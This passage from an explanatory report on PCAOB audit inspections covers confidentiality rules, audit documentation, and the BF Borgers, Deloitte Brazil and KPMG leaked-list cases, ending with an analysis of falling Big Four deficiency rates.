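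The rate could also be too low, because inspectors skip much of each audit and may miss deficiencies there. This report doesn't show whether the rate for all of PwC's audits is above or below 9.4%. The PCAOB warns that its selection is not representative and that its reports are not meant as an overall rating. The 2025 rates ranged from under 5% at Deloitte and Ernst & Young to 34% at BDO, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but differences in which audits the inspectors chose might explain some of it.

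### Repairing an unsupported opinion

By the time inspectors find a deficiency, investors may have been relying on the audit opinion for months. *AS 2901*, the PCAOB's standard on problems found after an audit report is issued, requires the firm to consider whether it can still support its opinion. If it can't, and people are still relying on the report, the firm generally has to do the missing work promptly. For Issuer D, this might mean finding out what each customer's payments were for.

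The new work may show that the opinion was right. If it shows that the accounts are wrong, the auditor may have to both tell the company's managers that they need to change them and take steps to stop people relying on the old audit report. The same applies if the company's report on its internal control is wrong.

Companies can correct some errors without a restatement. Issuer F, another PwC client, had misstated a required disclosure about contracts it had signed but not yet carried out. It re-examined the figure in connection with the inspection and corrected it in a later filing, without withdrawing its earlier accounts.

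Inspectors may check a sample of these corrections. A firm that does too little can face criticism of its quality control, or disciplinary action. But correcting a deficiency doesn't remove it from Part I.A, which concerns the evidence the auditor had when it issued its opinion. A deficiency in the report may therefore already have been corrected.

A Part I.A finding also does not mean that the PCAOB has decided to punish anyone. Inspectors can refer a case to the board's enforcement staff or to the SEC, but the board must bring specific charges against a firm and let it defend itself before penalizing it. Before adjustment for inflation, the maximum fine Congress set for a firm is $2 million per violation, or $15 million for intentional or reckless conduct or repeated negligence.

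### Why Part II stays secret

Part II draws on the inspectors' reviews of individual audits and on their separate tests of the firm's system of quality control. The inspectors consider how serious and how frequent the deficiencies are and what might be causing them. They may also compare their review of an audit with the firm's internal review of it. If the firm's reviewers approved work that the inspectors found inadequate, the firm may have a problem with its monitoring as well as with that audit.

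Under section 104(g)(2) of the Act, the PCAOB may not publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date. In a passage that Morris quotes, the PCAOB described this as a choice by Congress "favoring the correction of quality control problems over the exposure of them." The firm can protect its reputation by making the changes, and it has less reason to deny everything than it would if publication were certain.

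Under PCAOB Rule 4009, the firm can submit evidence of its improvements during the 12 months, which the staff assess before making a recommendation to the board. If the firm submits nothing, the board publishes the criticisms when the 12 months end. If the board finds the evidence inadequate, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The board publishes the criticisms after those 30 days if the firm makes no request, or later if the SEC reviews the decision and lets it stand.

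The firm has 12 months to fix problems, but the board can take much longer to judge the fixes. PCAOB staff stated in slides on modernising inspections that these decisions have historically come four months to three years after the 12 months end. PwC's report is dated June 12, 2026, so the firm has until June 2027 to fix any problems in Part II. At the historical pace, a decision would come between October 2027 and June 2030. By the later date, the audits that led to the criticism could be more than five years old.

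These delays weaken the case for secrecy. A company choosing an auditor in 2028 might not know about a serious fault that the PCAOB had described two years earlier and the firm had failed to fix in time. The threat of publication probably matters less to a firm's leaders if publication may not happen until after they retire. The staff's proposed target of four to nine months would help. The staff also recorded questions about what "to the satisfaction of the Board" means, so the standard may be unclear to firms.

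Outsiders can't distinguish a firm that received no quality-control criticisms from one that has fixed its faults or one that is still waiting for a decision. They can identify the few firms that fail to fix their faults, because the PCAOB then publishes the criticisms. It published previously secret criticisms from one firm's report on March 26, 2026, and from two more reports on September 1. We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases because the PCAOB doesn't disclose how many of its reports contain such criticisms.

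### What courts and clients can see

A separate rule, section 105(b)(5)(A), protects the records behind the report. People sometimes miscite it as section 105(c)(5), which reserves the heaviest penalties for intentional, reckless or repeated misconduct.

The confidentiality rule covers everything the PCAOB prepares or receives in connection with an inspection or investigation, as well as its internal deliberations. People suing an audit firm can't obtain this material through the courts, and nobody can get it with a freedom of information request. The protection ends if the material comes out in a public proceeding or the board releases it in a disciplinary case.

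Audit firms had no such protection under the old peer review system. Now an auditor can admit to an inspector that a test was inadequate without giving that admission to the other side in a lawsuit. The rule doesn't shield the original audit file, so the SEC, for example, can still get the file from the firm and question the auditors.

The PCAOB may share its records with the SEC and certain other authorities, which the Act requires to keep them confidential. In 2014 a federal court in New Mexico concluded in *SEC v. Goldstone* that the SEC could disclose such records in its own enforcement cases. The judge reasoned that there would otherwise be little point in sharing them. Morris argues that the court misread the Act, which contains no such exception, and that the SEC can use the records in other ways, such as to oversee the PCAOB. Morris's reading fits the text better. The ruling did not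 release any records, because the court found that the SEC had not relied on those from the PCAOB.

Kramer points out that, according to the PCAOB, neither the Act nor the PCAOB's rules prevent an audit firm from discussing secret inspection findings with a client's audit committee. At companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the committee must obtain a report from the auditor each year on any material issues raised by peer reviews or official inquiries. Kramer suggests that committees ask for the comment forms, the firm's answers and a list of any changes between the draft and final reports. Issuer D's audit committee could learn the full details of the early payments this way if PwC agreed to share them.

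## Audit files: what must be written down and what a later reader can check

PCAOB inspectors judge an audit mainly from its file, so what they can find depends on what the auditor wrote down. The PCAOB's audit documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires the file to have enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the tests, the evidence and the conclusions. That reader must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

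The PCAOB adapted this test from the GAO's rules for government audits. The imagined reader knows auditing and has studied the client's industry, so the auditor doesn't have to explain what a shipping record is. But the auditor can't leave out facts just because everyone on the team knew them.

The pump company's auditor checked 150 of the 40,000 sales invoices. The file has to identify those invoices, either by listing their numbers or by describing how the auditor picked them. If the auditor took every 266th invoice starting with number 118, a later reader can work out all 150 from that description.

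Auditors must also keep evidence against their own conclusions. Suppose a warehouse worker told the auditor that some December orders were fake, and the auditor looked into it and decided the worker was mistaken. The file must include the accusation and what the auditor did about it. It must also record serious disagreements within the audit team. Without these requirements, an auditor could make a doubtful opinion look sound by throwing away the evidence against it.

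If a test is missing from the file but the auditor insists that the team did it, AS 1215 requires "persuasive other evidence". An oral explanation alone doesn't count, although it can clarify written evidence. An email from the time of the audit with the shipping records attached might be enough. If the auditor can't show that the team did the work, the firm has to treat the audit as deficient and consider whether it can still support its opinion.

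### Closing the file and keeping it

Auditors must finish their tests and reviews before they release the audit report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file. The PCAOB cut this deadline from 45 days.

The PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit (AS 1000)* introduces the 14-day limit in two stages. For firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 issuers in 2024, the limit applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. For all other firms, it applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. When a company's fiscal year is the calendar year, the larger firms first had to meet the limit for the 2025 audit, and the others will first have to meet it for the 2026 audit, probably in early 2027.

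In the Federal Register (2024), the PCAOB argued that giving firms less time to assemble their audit files would leave less time for improper changes and let inspections start sooner. Most firms now keep their files electronically, so they no longer need six weeks to put them in order.

Once the period ends, nobody may delete anything from the file. Auditors may still add to it, but they must record the date, the preparer's name and the reason. The firm must keep the file for seven years after it releases the report.

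### The crime of destroying audit records

In response to Andersen's shredding of Enron papers, Congress also created two new crimes in section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They closed a gap in the statute that prosecutors had used against Andersen, which punished people who persuaded someone else to destroy evidence but not people who destroyed it themselves.

Anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can now go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation hasn't started. The law covers an auditor who expects an SEC investigation and deletes a file to obstruct it.

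The other offence applies only to auditors of issuers, who must keep their workpapers for five years. Auditors who knowingly and wilfully fail to do so face up to 10 years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove that they intended to obstruct. The same penalty applies to breaches of the SEC's retention rules, which also cover emails and memos that AS 1215 might not require.

The Act separately required the PCAOB to make firms keep their files for at least seven years, which is why the professional rule sets a longer retention period than the criminal one. These laws protect existing records but do much less about an auditor who never did the work.

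### Reading, re-performing and going back

Someone can check an old audit by reading the file, repeating a test using the evidence in it, or returning to the client. An inventory count illustrates how much each method can reveal.

Suppose the pump company reports that it had 20,000 pumps in its warehouse on December 31, at a cost of $300 each, or $6 million in total. The auditor visits that day, counts the pumps on 50 of the 400 shelves, and compares the counts with the company's list.

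A reader of the file can see whether the auditor planned a sensible test and followed up on problems. In an inventory count, for example, the file may show that the auditor counted only five shelves, let the managers choose the shelves, or found 40 pumps where there should have been 60 and wrote nothing more about it. But if the auditor stayed at home and copied the company's own quantities onto the count sheet, the file will still look good. The reader also needs access to the file, and China denied PCAOB inspectors that access for years.

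**Re-performance** means repeating the test from the evidence, without relying on the auditor's account. Suppose the auditor wrote that the $300 cost per pump agreed with the suppliers' invoices. Someone reading the file might accept this, but someone who checked the invoices again might find that the pumps cost $230 each. The company would then have overstated its inventory by $1.4 million, more than the $1 million the auditor considered material.

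A later reader can re-perform the work only if the auditor kept the evidence. AS 1215 requires copies or extracts of significant contracts, but for ordinary documents the auditor only has to identify what they inspected. A file may therefore list 150 invoice numbers without containing any of the invoices. Even a complete file doesn't help a reader detect an invented count, because the evidence they would check consists of the invented numbers.

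A reviewer with access to the company could ask suppliers for their own copies of the invoices, and might discover that the ones in the file were forged. The reviewer could also ask the bank for the company's December 31 balance, since banks keep old records, but could no longer count the pumps that were in the warehouse that day.

The best substitute is to count the pumps now and work backwards. Suppose a reviewer finds 16,000 pumps on June 30, and the company's records show that it has received 51,000 and shipped 50,000 since New Year. The company should then have had 15,000 pumps on December 31, which is 5,000 fewer than it reported. The December figure may have been false, but thieves may also have taken 5,000 pumps in the spring, or the delivery records may be wrong. The longer the reviewer waits, the more the answer depends on the company's records rather than the count.

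PCAOB inspectors can read the audit file and re-perform tests from its contents, but they normally can't go back to the company. A new auditor can go to the company, but usually has no reason to re-examine old accounts unless something has already gone wrong.

### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, copied old workpapers and changed the dates. The SEC (2024) found that the files regularly described planning meetings that never happened and showed false approvals by the partner in charge and a second reviewer. *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers With Fraud* (Sakowitz, Butler and colleagues, 2024) reports that one employee produced these approvals by signing off all the workpapers under several usernames within seconds.

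The SEC did not show that BF Borgers had copied every audit file behind the more than 1,500 filings it counted. Much of that count seems to come from filings for which the firm skipped the engagement quality review, in which a second qualified auditor must approve the work before the firm issues a report. According to the SEC's breakdown in Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*, the firm skipped this review for at least 1,625 filings and disclosures, including 1,039 quarterly and 336 annual filings by issuers.

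PCAOB inspectors had been finding serious problems at the firm for years. In the inspection reports for 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2022, they found deficiencies in 36 of the 37 audits they reviewed.

The PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) reports that the firm tested one technology company's revenue only by comparing it with the previous year's figure and comparing some of it with the company's own information system. One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year. Two people carried out the quality reviews for about 96% of the firm's issuer audits, and the inspectors thought neither knew enough to do them. All these reviews appeared under the initials "DA", from a shared account that partners could also use, so the files couldn't show who had reviewed an audit or whether anyone had.

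The inspectors came close to the fraud, but the published report doesn't mention copied files. A copy is hard to recognise on its own, because an honest auditor's planning memo often resembles last year's. Someone who compared two years' files might have noticed the same invoice numbers in both, and the sign-off times would have been suspicious too. The inspectors may have made this comparison without the report mentioning it, since the PCAOB can pass its suspicions to the SEC in confidence.

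BF Borgers kept operating partly because a bad inspection report carries no penalty by itself. In separate disciplinary cases in 2019 and 2022, the PCAOB punished two individual auditors for their work at the firm, but the firm stayed registered.

Secrecy and delay also helped the firm. The report on the 2021 inspection is dated December 22, 2022, and the criticisms of quality control had to stay confidential for at least another year. A company that hired BF Borgers in mid-2023 couldn't have read about the shared account or the partner with 147 audits.

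But the company could have read in the public part of the same report that all ten audits were deficient and that the firm had four partners for 168 issuer clients. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Trump Media, Donald Trump's social media company, would keep BF Borgers as its auditor after going public, even though inspectors had found deficiencies in every audit they reviewed in the last two inspections. Publishing inspection results doesn't help much if clients care more about a low fee.

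Other overseers moved faster. The AICPA's peer review programme expelled the firm in 2023, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Auditor Fraud Scandal Further Highlights Need to Properly Vet Audit Firms* (2024). Canada's audit regulator, CPAB, inspected two of the firm's files in 2023 and found 19 significant problems, according to its *Canadian Public Accountability Board and BF Borgers CPA PC* (2024). That November it banned the firm from taking new Canadian clients and ordered it to appoint an independent monitor. The firm accepted a new client anyway, and the regulator removed the firm in April 2024.

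Canada had an easier decision because the firm audited fewer than 50 companies there, whereas more than 170 US public companies had to find a new auditor when the SEC shut the firm down in May, as Foley reported for the Financial Times. Proving fraud also takes time, but the PCAOB needed to prove only repeated negligence. By the end of the 2019 inspection, it had found serious deficiencies in 15 of the 16 audits it had inspected, and the firm then more than doubled its client list.

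Companies could no longer use BF Borgers's audits in new filings, so their new auditors had to re-audit any earlier year that a new filing had to include. Inspectors could not do this work.

### Deloitte Brazil

The BF Borgers files were false from the start. At Deloitte's Brazilian firm, auditors altered a file long after the audit.

The client was Gol, a Brazilian airline, and the audit covered its 2010 accounts. According to CFO, the PCAOB found that the auditors had too little evidence about Gol's revenue and its maintenance deposits. Airlines pay these deposits to the owners of the planes they lease, and may get the money back when they do certain maintenance. An airline generally shouldn't count a deposit as an asset if it is unlikely to get the money back. The auditors had also failed to deal with signs that Gol's internal controls weren't working.

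The PCAOB (2016) found that Deloitte Brazil knew its audit reports were false when it issued them. Before a PCAOB inspection in 2012, the partner in charge, who also led the firm's whole audit practice, told junior staff to alter the workpapers to hide the problems. The firm gave the altered file to the inspectors, and when the PCAOB began to investigate, several partners lied under oath.

The investigation began with information from the inspection. A senior manager on the audit then told PCAOB staff that the firm's leaders were obstructing the investigation, and the board gave him significant credit for this. The inspection helped, but it isn't clear how far the PCAOB would have got without people inside the firm who were willing to talk.

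Deloitte Brazil admitted that it had failed to cooperate and paid $8 million, then the largest fine the PCAOB had imposed. The board also sanctioned 12 former partners and staff, and barred or suspended all but one of them. In March 2017, the PCAOB (2017) sanctioned the firm's former chairman and former chief executive.

The auditors could legally have added to the file in 2012 if they had dated and explained the additions. But additions dated 2012 wouldn't have prevented a deficiency finding, so to avoid one, they had to make the new material look old.

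The shorter deadline for closing files would probably not have stopped them, since even the 45-day period would have ended well before the 2012 inspection. On the same day, the PCAOB (2016) sanctioned Deloitte's Mexican firm for repeatedly closing files late, which made tampering easier. But three of the firm's auditors had also deleted and altered documents in a file that was already archived, and two partners later gave that file to inspectors. A deadline helps only if the firm's software then locks the file or logs every change in a record that staff can't edit.

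The PCAOB's *Enforcement Spotlight* describes improper changes to files at a range of firms, including members of global networks. KPMG staff in Britain gave false documents to inspectors there.

### The complaint about paperwork

Auditors often complain that inspections reward paperwork over judgement. Suppose an experienced partner notices that half the boxes in the pump company's warehouse are covered in dust, and persuades the managers to reduce the value of the unsold pumps. If the partner writes only two lines about this, inspectors may report a deficiency, while a weaker auditor who misses the dust but fills in every form may do better in the inspection.

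Documentation also takes time that auditors could spend on the client. AS 1215 calls for more of it where a matter requires more judgement, and these matters are often the hardest to write down.

The PCAOB replies that it wants the auditor's reasons, which a completed form doesn't contain. When the board adopted the standard, it explained that initialled steps on a checklist need proper documentation to support them. The partner in the warehouse could probably satisfy an inspector with a page recording which pumps weren't selling, what the managers said about them and why the new value was reasonable. That page would also help next year's team.

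Goldman, Landes and Mayes write that under the AICPA's similar rules for private-company audits, an auditor who does a necessary test but doesn't record it properly has broken the standards. They say no oral explanation can make up for it.

This is harsh on an auditor who did a good test and forgot to write it down, but an inspector can't tell that auditor from one who did nothing and lied. If inspectors accepted an auditor's word, firms like BF Borgers would benefit most.

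A file can also reveal poor judgement. In one audit inspected in 2021, BF Borgers's staff had recorded that some of the client's accounting entries lacked proper documents and that some had no appropriate business purpose. Inspectors criticised the firm because it never considered whether these possible signs of fraud should change its assessment of the fraud risk.

The complaint is more convincing about things auditors fail to notice. An auditor who walks past the dusty boxes writes nothing about them, and an inspector who reads the file two years later has no way to know they were there.

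## How KPMG obtained the PCAOB's secret inspection lists

A firm that knows which audit files inspectors will read can work on those files and neglect the rest. From 2015 to 2017, current and former PCAOB staff gave senior partners at KPMG's US firm confidential lists of planned inspections. Most of what the public knows comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, and from testimony at a criminal trial that year.

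### A firm under pressure

PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits (46%) they reviewed in the 2013 inspection. The rate had been 34% a year earlier, and it rose to 54% in 2014. KPMG's rate for 2025 was 13%, the highest of the four largest firms that year, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

In December 2014 the PCAOB's board rebuked KPMG's leaders in person. Thomas Whittle, a partner responsible for improving the firm's inspection results, testified that the meeting was "sort of a punch in the gut". His words appear in *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an account of the case by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

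Much of KPMG's response was ordinary management. In *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues write that the firm set up programmes to monitor its weakest audits and began rewarding teams for clean inspections instead of punishing them for bad ones. It also paid a data analytics firm to predict which audits the PCAOB would inspect.

KPMG also recruited inspectors from the PCAOB. Brian Sweet worked on the PCAOB team that inspected KPMG, and KPMG's head of audit called hiring him a "top priority", according to the charges in the SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder* (2018). Sweet had been earning about $240,000 at the PCAOB, and KPMG made him a partner on $525,000.

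### Three years of lists

Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied its list of planned KPMG inspections, the areas inspectors would examine and the criteria for choosing audits. On his first day at KPMG, new colleagues took him to lunch and asked whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular client. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran the firm's national office for audit quality, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf testified that he had asked Sweet to share only what he was allowed to share.

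Within days Whittle had the whole list and had forwarded it to Middendorf. The PCAOB had not yet told KPMG about more than half of the audits on it. KPMG had already locked nearly all the files for the listed audits, and the SEC found no sign that anyone changed them. But Sweet could tell some of the partners why inspectors had picked their audits, which let the partners prepare their answers. He also passed the selection criteria to the analytics firm.

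Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector, wanted a job at KPMG too. While still at the PCAOB, she emailed Sweet a confidential document about the firm's audits, and KPMG hired her that summer. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada then became the source of the leaks. In March 2016, soon after the PCAOB turned him down for a promotion, Wada opened a database of KPMG inspections that he didn't need for his work. He phoned Holder and read out the names of about a dozen clients, nearly all of them banks.

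When the call came, KPMG had signed its audit reports on these clients but was still within the 45 days that the rules then allowed for assembling the final files. KPMG's own policy permitted only clerical work at that stage. Middendorf, Whittle and a banking partner, David Britt, arranged for Sweet and others to go back through the files of seven banks.

The reviewers concentrated on loan losses. A bank has to estimate how much of its lending will not be repaid, and inspectors had repeatedly criticised KPMG for testing these estimates badly. The reviewers suggested changes, and the audit teams decided which to make. To hide the purpose of the reviews, Britt told the teams for all 35 banks in the firm's loan-loss monitoring programme that he was gathering information for a routine wrap-up. Some teams did audit work that they had not done during the audit, according to the U.S. Attorney's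 Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader And KPMG Executive Director Pleads Guilty*.

Inspectors then had no criticisms of KPMG's work on banks' general loan-loss estimates. Two of the re-reviewed audits impressed them so much that they wanted to know what had made them good. Whittle worried that without another list, the deficiencies would return and KPMG would struggle to explain why.

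In February 2017 Wada texted Holder that he had "the grocery list", and read her the stock symbols of 47 clients. This list was more valuable than the earlier ones because the audits were still under way. Sweet warned some of the partners in charge of those audits. One partner suspected that the firm had inside information and reported the suspicion, and KPMG informed the PCAOB.

Sweet and Holder agreed to say that the list had come in the post with no return address. Sweet typed up a fake version for KPMG's lawyers and burned other evidence in his garden barbecue, while Holder deleted her texts with Wada.

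### What a leaked list does to the deficiency rate

Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits a year and 300 of them are deficient. Inspectors who draw 50 at random can expect 15 to be deficient, so the rate they measure will be about the true rate of 30%. Now suppose someone leaks the list, and the firm repairs 12 of the 15.

| | No leak | Repairs before signing | Repairs after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
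| **Deficient audits inspectors find** | 15 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| **Measured rate** | 30% | 6% | 6% |
| **Audits deficient when signed** | 300 of 1,000 | 288 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| **True rate** | 30% | 28.8% | 30% |

The measured rate falls by four-fifths while the firm's audits barely improve. In the last column, which includes KPMG's 2016 re-review, they don't improve at all, because repairs made after signing don't undo a Part I.A deficiency. The 2017 list would have allowed repairs before signing. But the firm's audits would still be worse overall if it took staff from the other 950 audits to make those repairs and 13 more of the 950 became deficient as a result.

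KPMG's case was close to a test of this. After the leak was discovered, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten more banks to replace those the firm had known about in advance. It found that KPMG had tested loan losses inadequately in six of the ten. The inspectors knew about the scandal and may have looked harder, and ten audits is a small sample. Still, KPMG's improvement probably didn't extend beyond the audits it knew would be inspected.

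The re-review had some benefit. Sweet testified that it uncovered "very significant audit deficiencies" at one client, and that KPMG changed its conclusion on that audit. His testimony seems inconsistent with the firm's 2017 public statement that the affair had not affected any of its audit opinions. KPMG could have gotten the same benefit by re-reviewing files it chose itself instead of using a stolen list.

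McKenna and colleagues used the trial transcripts to identify the clients on the leaked lists. In the two years after the scandal, these clients became more likely to leave KPMG, though its clients in general did not. Among the banks in the monitoring programme, the quality of loan-loss estimates got worse. McKenna and colleagues suggest that KPMG may have become more lenient to keep these clients. The banks' auditors may also have been getting extra help that then stopped.

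### The penalties and the collapse of the criminal case

KPMG announced in April 2017 that six people would leave, including Middendorf and Scott Marcello, the head of its US audit practice. Prosecutors brought charges in January 2018. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty, while Middendorf and Wada went to trial. In March 2019 a jury acquitted both of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free while they appealed.

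In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) also describes cheating on the firm's internal training exams. Auditors at every level, including partners in charge of audits, had shared answers. Others had found they could lower the pass mark by editing a number in the exam's web link, and some of them passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

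Some of the exams covered training that the SEC had ordered in 2017 as part of a settlement over a bad KPMG audit. The exam cheating was much more widespread than the use of the inspection lists, which involved only a small group. This makes it harder to blame the leak on a few ambitious partners in a firm with an otherwise healthy culture.

The convictions did not stand, because courts later narrowed what counts as property. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the trial judge had ruled that the inspection lists could count as property because the PCAOB had spent time and resources making them. But in 2020 the Supreme Court took a narrower view of property in another case, *Kelly v. United States*. Two years later a federal appeals court applied that view to leaks from the agency that runs Medicare, and held that the agency's confidential information about planned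 regulations was not property.

In a July 2023 motion, filed with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, prosecutors conceded that the PCAOB's lists, like the Medicare agency's plans, had value only for regulating. The appeals court sent the case back, and prosecutors dismissed the charges against Middendorf and Wada. The trial judge also threw out the convictions of people who had pleaded guilty. *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated* (Jarvis, 2024) reports that two of those convictions were thrown out in February 2024.

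Holder had already served eight months in prison when the judge threw out her convictions in March 2024. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) explains that the property ruling didn't affect her conspiracy conviction, but the judge vacated it too because he thought it unjust to leave her worse off than the defendants who had gone to trial and won on that charge. Britt, Sweet and Whittle also had their convictions thrown out.

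The regulators' penalties didn't depend on the wire fraud law. The SEC barred Britt and Whittle indefinitely from practising before it as accountants, according to Compliance Week's *All KPMG cheating scandal articles*. POGO's *Financial Regulator Flexes Its Weakness* recounts that Marcello learned about the leaked information in 2016 and didn't report it. The PCAOB (2022) fined him $100,000 for failing to supervise his staff, the most it had ever fined an individual in a settled case. The fine was less than a fifth of what KPMG paid Sweet as a new partner, so it probably won't deter the head of a large audit practice. The threat of prison might, but prosecutors would now find a similar case much harder to win.

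### What the PCAOB changed

The PCAOB said it had strengthened its protection of confidential information as soon as it learned of the leak, and in January 2018 its new board promised a further review. Three years later, a review for the SEC led by its former chairman Harvey Pitt found large gaps in that protection (Kalorama Legal Services, *Report on the Corporate Governance of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, 2021). The PCAOB restricted access to its document libraries and could trace who had opened a file, but nobody monitored access in real time. It had no system to stop staff from emailing documents out, and no explicit rule against forwarding confidential material to a personal account.

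Better software would probably have caught Sweet copying files to a hard drive. It couldn't have stopped Wada from reading names over the phone, but it might have sent an alert when he opened the inspection plans for a firm he no longer worked on.

Inspectors now choose some audits at random. This was not simply a response to the leak, since the PCAOB's chairman was already considering it in December 2015, partly to learn how common deficiencies were (Whitehouse 2015). Random selection would have made it harder for KPMG's consultants to predict which audits would be inspected, but it doesn't protect against theft, because a stolen list is just as useful when the picks are random.

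Closing files sooner helps. KPMG now locks its files within two business days of issuing a report. Even under the PCAOB's new 14-day limit, Wada's call on March 28, 2016 would have come too late for any audit report issued before March 14. The limit would have made no difference in 2017, when the audits were unfinished. To deal with leaks about unfinished audits, the PCAOB could choose some audits only after their files had closed and compare the results with those of audits it had chosen earlier. Inspectors would have less time to plan, but a large gap between the two sets of results would be a warning that someone had seen the list.

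The PCAOB also banned senior staff for one year from seeking jobs at firms they inspected. The new chairman was already reviewing the ban the following January (Haggerty, 2018, *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak*). The ban does not appear in the PCAOB's *Ethics Code*, which was last amended in 2014, so if it is still in force, it is an internal policy.

### Inspectors who come from the firms, and go back

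In November 2019 POGO used LinkedIn to identify more than 340 PCAOB employees, over 40% of the staff, who had worked for one of the four largest firms. More than 160 people had moved from the PCAOB to one of these firms. Among current employees who had moved directly between the PCAOB and one of these firms, half had done so within about two months. The true numbers may be higher, since not everyone has a LinkedIn profile.

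The main argument for hiring inspectors from the firms is that inspecting takes skill. Someone who has never audited a bank may not notice that a loan-loss test is weak, and most people who have audited a large bank learned how at a large firm. Good accountants would also be less willing to join the PCAOB if they could never go back. When they return, they can teach colleagues what adequate evidence looks like, which improves audits if the firm applies the lesson to all its audits, not just those on an inspection list.

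Inspectors may go easy on former colleagues or future employers, and the trial produced some evidence about the latter. When Wada applied to KPMG, he offered as references KPMG auditors whose work he had inspected. Sweet testified that another PCAOB employee sent him a résumé and then treated KPMG leniently in an inspection. He also said that Holder, while still at the PCAOB, asked him whether to report a possible problem in a KPMG audit, and agreed not to when he advised against it. Sweet was cooperating with prosecutors and had reason to tell them what would help their case. But if he was right, this kind of favour is harder to detect than a stolen list, because the inspector only has to leave a criticism out.

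The Ethics Code is stricter about staff joining the PCAOB than about staff leaving it. For their first 12 months, professional staff may not take part in decisions likely to have a material effect on a firm they left within the previous five years. Staff who negotiate for another job must disclose it and withdraw from matters directly affecting the prospective employer. After leaving, they may not represent anyone before the PCAOB for a year, but the code doesn't seem to stop them from going straight to a firm they inspected and helping it prepare internally for inspections, which was a large part of Sweet's job at KPMG.

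A one-year wait before inspectors can join a firm they inspected would be a sensible addition. Whittle told Sweet that he was most valuable on the day he arrived and would become less so as the PCAOB changed its staff and its concerns. A year's wait would make a stolen list out of date without making the inspector less skilled. It would put off some applicants, but the PCAOB could reduce that problem by paying people for part of the wait. KPMG has since gone further on its own, telling POGO that it no longer recruits directly from its regulators or directly hires anyone who worked on KPMG matters at a regulator.

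## The fall in Big Four deficiency rates and what explains it

Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PwC are the four largest US audit firms, known as the Big Four. Their combined deficiency rate fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in the 2025 inspections. The table's earlier figures come from Ho (2025), *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and its 2025 figures come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

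| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Big Four** | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| **All inspected firms** | 29% | 34% | 40% | 46% | 39% | 23% |

The PCAOB now gives the 2024 rate for all firms as 38%.

EY's rate fell furthest. It was 46% in 2022, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, and then fell to 37%, 28% and finally 5%. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also improved, but their rates are still much higher. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that BDO's rate fell from 86% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, and Grant Thornton's from 54% to 33%.

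The speed of the fall is more surprising than the 8% rate itself, because the Big Four were at 12% as recently as 2020, and Deloitte was at 4% that year. Any explanation of the fall should also fit the rise before it.

### How unlikely the fall is

George Kramer, the former PCAOB lawyer, argued on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the results look too good. He put the odds that chance produced the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000, and the odds for EY alone at 1 in 6,000.

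The counts in Accounting Today allow a check of Kramer's figures. Inspectors found deficiencies in 50 of 255 Big Four audits in 2024 and in 20 of 256 in 2025. If the 70 deficient audits were distributed at random among all 511, the chance of 20 or fewer falling in 2025 would be about 1 in 13,500, so Kramer's figure is about right. EY went from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64, for which the same method gives about 1 in 3,600. A common approximation gives 1 in 5,800, which is close to Kramer's number.

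EY also accounts for half of the fall, because its deficient audits fell by 15 and the four firms' total fell by 30. For the other three firms together, the odds of such a fall happening by chance are roughly 1 in 65, which is still unlikely but much less so than for all four.

The calculation assumes that a deficiency in one audit makes a deficiency in another no more likely. But auditors at the same firm share templates and training, so a bad template can cause deficiencies in many audits, and fixing it can remove the problem from all of them. If this doubled the variance in the counts, the probability of the Big Four's fall arising by chance would rise from 1 in 13,500 to about 1 in 300, which would still make chance a poor explanation.

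Kramer also extended the earlier trend, which pointed to a rate of 14% or 17% in 2025, depending on the starting year. This adds little, because a line through two or three points is a weak forecast. Even a tiny probability that the fall was due to chance doesn't favour any particular cause, since it would be the same whether auditors had improved, inspectors had become lenient or inspectors had picked easier audits.

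### Whether inspectors picked easier audits

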